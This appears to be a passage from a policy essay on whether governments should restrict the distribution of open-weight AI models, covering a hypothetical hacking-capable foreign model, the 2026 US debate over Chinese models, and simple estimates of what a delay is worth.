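Nuclear designs are more like weights, and governments have had less success guarding them. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. In the 1970s, the engineer A. Q. Khan took plans for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands to Pakistan. Pakistan still needed about a decade to build the plants and produce material for a weapon. Even after the knowledge got out, the need for scarce material and the factories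 to make it slowed the spread of bombs.

A thief can run stolen model weights on rented machines the same day. AI chips are more like uranium than weights are, because inspectors could in principle count them and large data centers are hard to hide. But companies make these chips by the million for ordinary customers, and no international agency inspects the data centers that hold them.

### A dangerous model appears abroad

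Suppose a foreign company publishes a model that is as large as Kimi K3 and unusually good at breaking into hospital computers.

In the first hour, the government's main problem is that it probably doesn't know it needs to act. If testers had warned it in advance, acting quickly would help, because the files are so large that downloading them would take three and a half hours on a 1-gigabit connection and more than a day on a typical home connection. Officials could ask Hugging Face to remove the files before most downloads finished, but they probably couldn't order it to, since no US law plainly gives them that power.

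One missed copy could undo this. If every holder passes on a full copy every three and a half hours, one copy becomes 64 within a day.

In the first week, government testers could find out which systems the model can break into and give the results to the companies that make the software. Those companies could use the strongest hosted models to look for the same flaws and fix them. Cloud companies could refuse to offer the model and check new customers who rent large servers more closely. Diplomats could approach the developer's government, which can order the company to hold back its next version.

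Over a year, the government could pass purchasing rules, tighten chip licensing, and pay for hospitals to replace old equipment. By then other companies would probably have published equally capable models, some small enough to run on a home computer, so removing the original would no longer help much. Of these steps, only fixing the hospitals' software also protects against the copies already in circulation, and it needs to start in the first week.

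### The 2026 dispute over Chinese models

The argument over banning Chinese open models began within days of Kimi K3's debut in July. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which summarizes an Axios report of 20 July, describes officials looking for ways short of a ban to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including purchasing restrictions and security warnings. The Commerce Department had also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List of foreign organizations that Americans need a license to supply.

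Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctioning companies that had stolen intellectual property through distillation. The same week, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's models to train K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

The case of Zhipu (Z.ai) suggests that adding a laboratory to the Entity List does not effectively cut off American access to its models, although press accounts said it would. Zhipu was already on the list when it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and Hugging Face, an American company, used GLM-5.2 during its breach that July. The list mainly restricts what Americans send to a company, and a person who downloads a published file sends the company almost nothing. Sanctions that forbid dealings with a company could reach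 further, but they would still be hard to apply to somebody who got a copy from a third party.

On 24 July, 32 companies and industry groups published a letter against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. Three days later, PPC Land reported 77 signatories. Huang led the effort, and Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI all signed. According to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026), the signatories conceded that developers can't control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They asked policymakers to address unlawful distillation through narrower rules.

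Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that the companies also warned that restrictions could drive users to Chinese systems. This is a good argument against limiting American open models but a poor one against banning Chinese models, since a ban would push at least law-abiding American users away from them.

Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some observers accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated one, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". In its statement, Anthropic asks the government to keep powerful chips from authoritarian countries, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently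 capable models, open or closed.

Both sides had money at stake. Open models run on Nvidia's chips no matter who develops the models, and they compete directly with the access that Anthropic sells. But Google and OpenAI also sell access to closed models, and they signed.

MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, similarly favors mandatory safety tests for every model over rules only for Chinese ones. This is fairer and better targeted, since a model's abilities don't depend on its nationality. But the tests have to be enforced, and if a foreign developer publishes a model that fails, or never submits it, the government can then only restrict hosting, buying and use. A testing rule can therefore lead to a ban, though one based on evidence about the model.

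The government considered milder measures in the autumn. Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in mid-October that the government had not added any laboratory to the Entity List over distillation. In November, officials discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb said it runs its few Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States. This keeps customers' data out of China but can't rule out a flaw or hidden behavior in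 the weights.

The federal government had not imposed a general ban by early December. The committees' proposals were still recommendations, and the main new rule in force was the one on chips.

### How strong is the case for restriction?

The best argument for restricting the most dangerous models is that a published model cannot be recalled. But alone, this argument would justify blocking every model, because no test can prove a model safe. It also needs evidence of a particular danger. Permanence matters less as a model ages, at least in computer security, where people can fix the flaws it can exploit.

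Distribution is also easier to restrict because few companies can train frontier models. A regulator can keep track of ten companies much more easily than ten million users. But the companies are divided mainly between two rival countries, and more companies will be able to train these models as costs fall.

There is some evidence of harm to weigh against the benefits of openness. The House committees describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This case is more specific than most earlier evidence, but it doesn't show how much the model contributed. It also matters whether the attacker ran the weights privately or used a hosted service, since a host could have closed the account.

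Opponents reply that restrictions push users towards unsupervised channels. A model on Hugging Face usually comes with documentation, and other users can warn of problems, whereas a torrent from a stranger might contain anything. This is a real drawback, but many people wouldn't bother with the torrent, including some would-be attackers with little skill.

Foreign supply is a bigger problem. A US ban on publishing Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, would have done little to limit access to general ability, because the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro had been available for almost four weeks. Restricting distribution at the frontier therefore requires China's cooperation. That is possible, because Beijing is reportedly interested in limiting exports of its best models. But its motives may be commercial, and it might keep the models for its own companies and hackers.

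Restrictions may also concentrate power. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's worries about hacking credible, but thinks limits on access could favor large AI companies and wouldn't stop sophisticated attackers. A rule that covered only the few most dangerous models would leave the rest of the market open, but everyone who needed those few models would still depend on their hosts. A government can also cut off a hosted model suddenly, as the 19-day loss of Fable 5 in June showed.

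Restricting distribution could also deprive defenders of useful tools. Developers can give defenders early access to hosted models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but someone has to choose who gets it, and a small hospital or a foreign bank may be left out. Some defenders can't send their data to a host. Those that can afford it could run the model on protected hardware in their own buildings.

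On balance, there is a good case for restricting a model that is clearly more dangerous than anything already public, but the case is weak for one that only matches existing models. A ban based on the developer's nationality applies regardless of how dangerous the model is.

### What a delay is worth

Restrictions will mostly buy time, so their value depends on how much they buy and who uses it.

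Suppose that one developer agrees not to publish a dangerous model, and that *k* other developers would each need an average of *τ* months to publish an equal. If their progress is independent and equally likely to succeed in any month, the average wait for the first of them is

*τ*/*k*

If *τ* is 12 months, the delay is three months with four other developers and a year with one. Each additional developer that a government persuades therefore adds more to the delay than the last.

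The actual gaps are about this long. In testimony to the House's China committee, Mahmood (2026) cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The House committees note that GLM-5.3 was comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking five months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 91 days behind the closed models on 1 December, and Ergo was 175 days behind. If no Chinese company had published its models, and no other country had a better open model than Ergo, the open frontier would have been 84 days further back.

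Falling costs limit what chip controls can add. A 1,000-fold fall in five years is about a fourfold fall each year. A control that multiplies a rival's training costs by *m* therefore delays it by about

log₄ *m* years

Doubling a model's cost delays developers with smaller budgets by six months, and raising it tenfold delays them by about 20 months. A developer with $25 million would have to wait two years to afford today's $400 million model. These figures assume that money is the only obstacle. A shortage of skilled staff would lengthen the delay, while distillation would shorten it.

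The same delay is worth much more to some defenders than to others. If half of the remaining vulnerable systems get fixed every *h* months, the share still exposed after *t* months is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

A software company that updates half of its remaining exposed systems every month (*h* = one month) would still have about 3% exposed after the five months between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. Hospitals that take a year to update half of theirs would still have 75% exposed. Funding faster updates may therefore protect hospitals more than another month of delay would.

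Biology could be harder. Amodei fears that a capable model might help somebody quickly make a virus that could start a pandemic, while building a defense would take years even in the best case. Five months would achieve little against that threat. If tests showed that a model had this ability, it would be sensible to keep its weights private for years and use that time to prepare vaccines, air filters and checks on synthetic DNA orders.

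Delay also postpones the benefits. If open weights would be worth $200 million a month to users beyond what they get from hosted models and older open ones, a five-month delay costs them $1 billion. Preventing an attack that would do $5 billion of damage justifies that delay only if the attack would otherwise have had more than a 20% chance of happening. For a pandemic that would do $5 trillion of damage, the threshold is only 1 in 5,000. Testers can describe such a danger, but nobody can currently measure a probability that small, so a government has to decide how much weight to give it.
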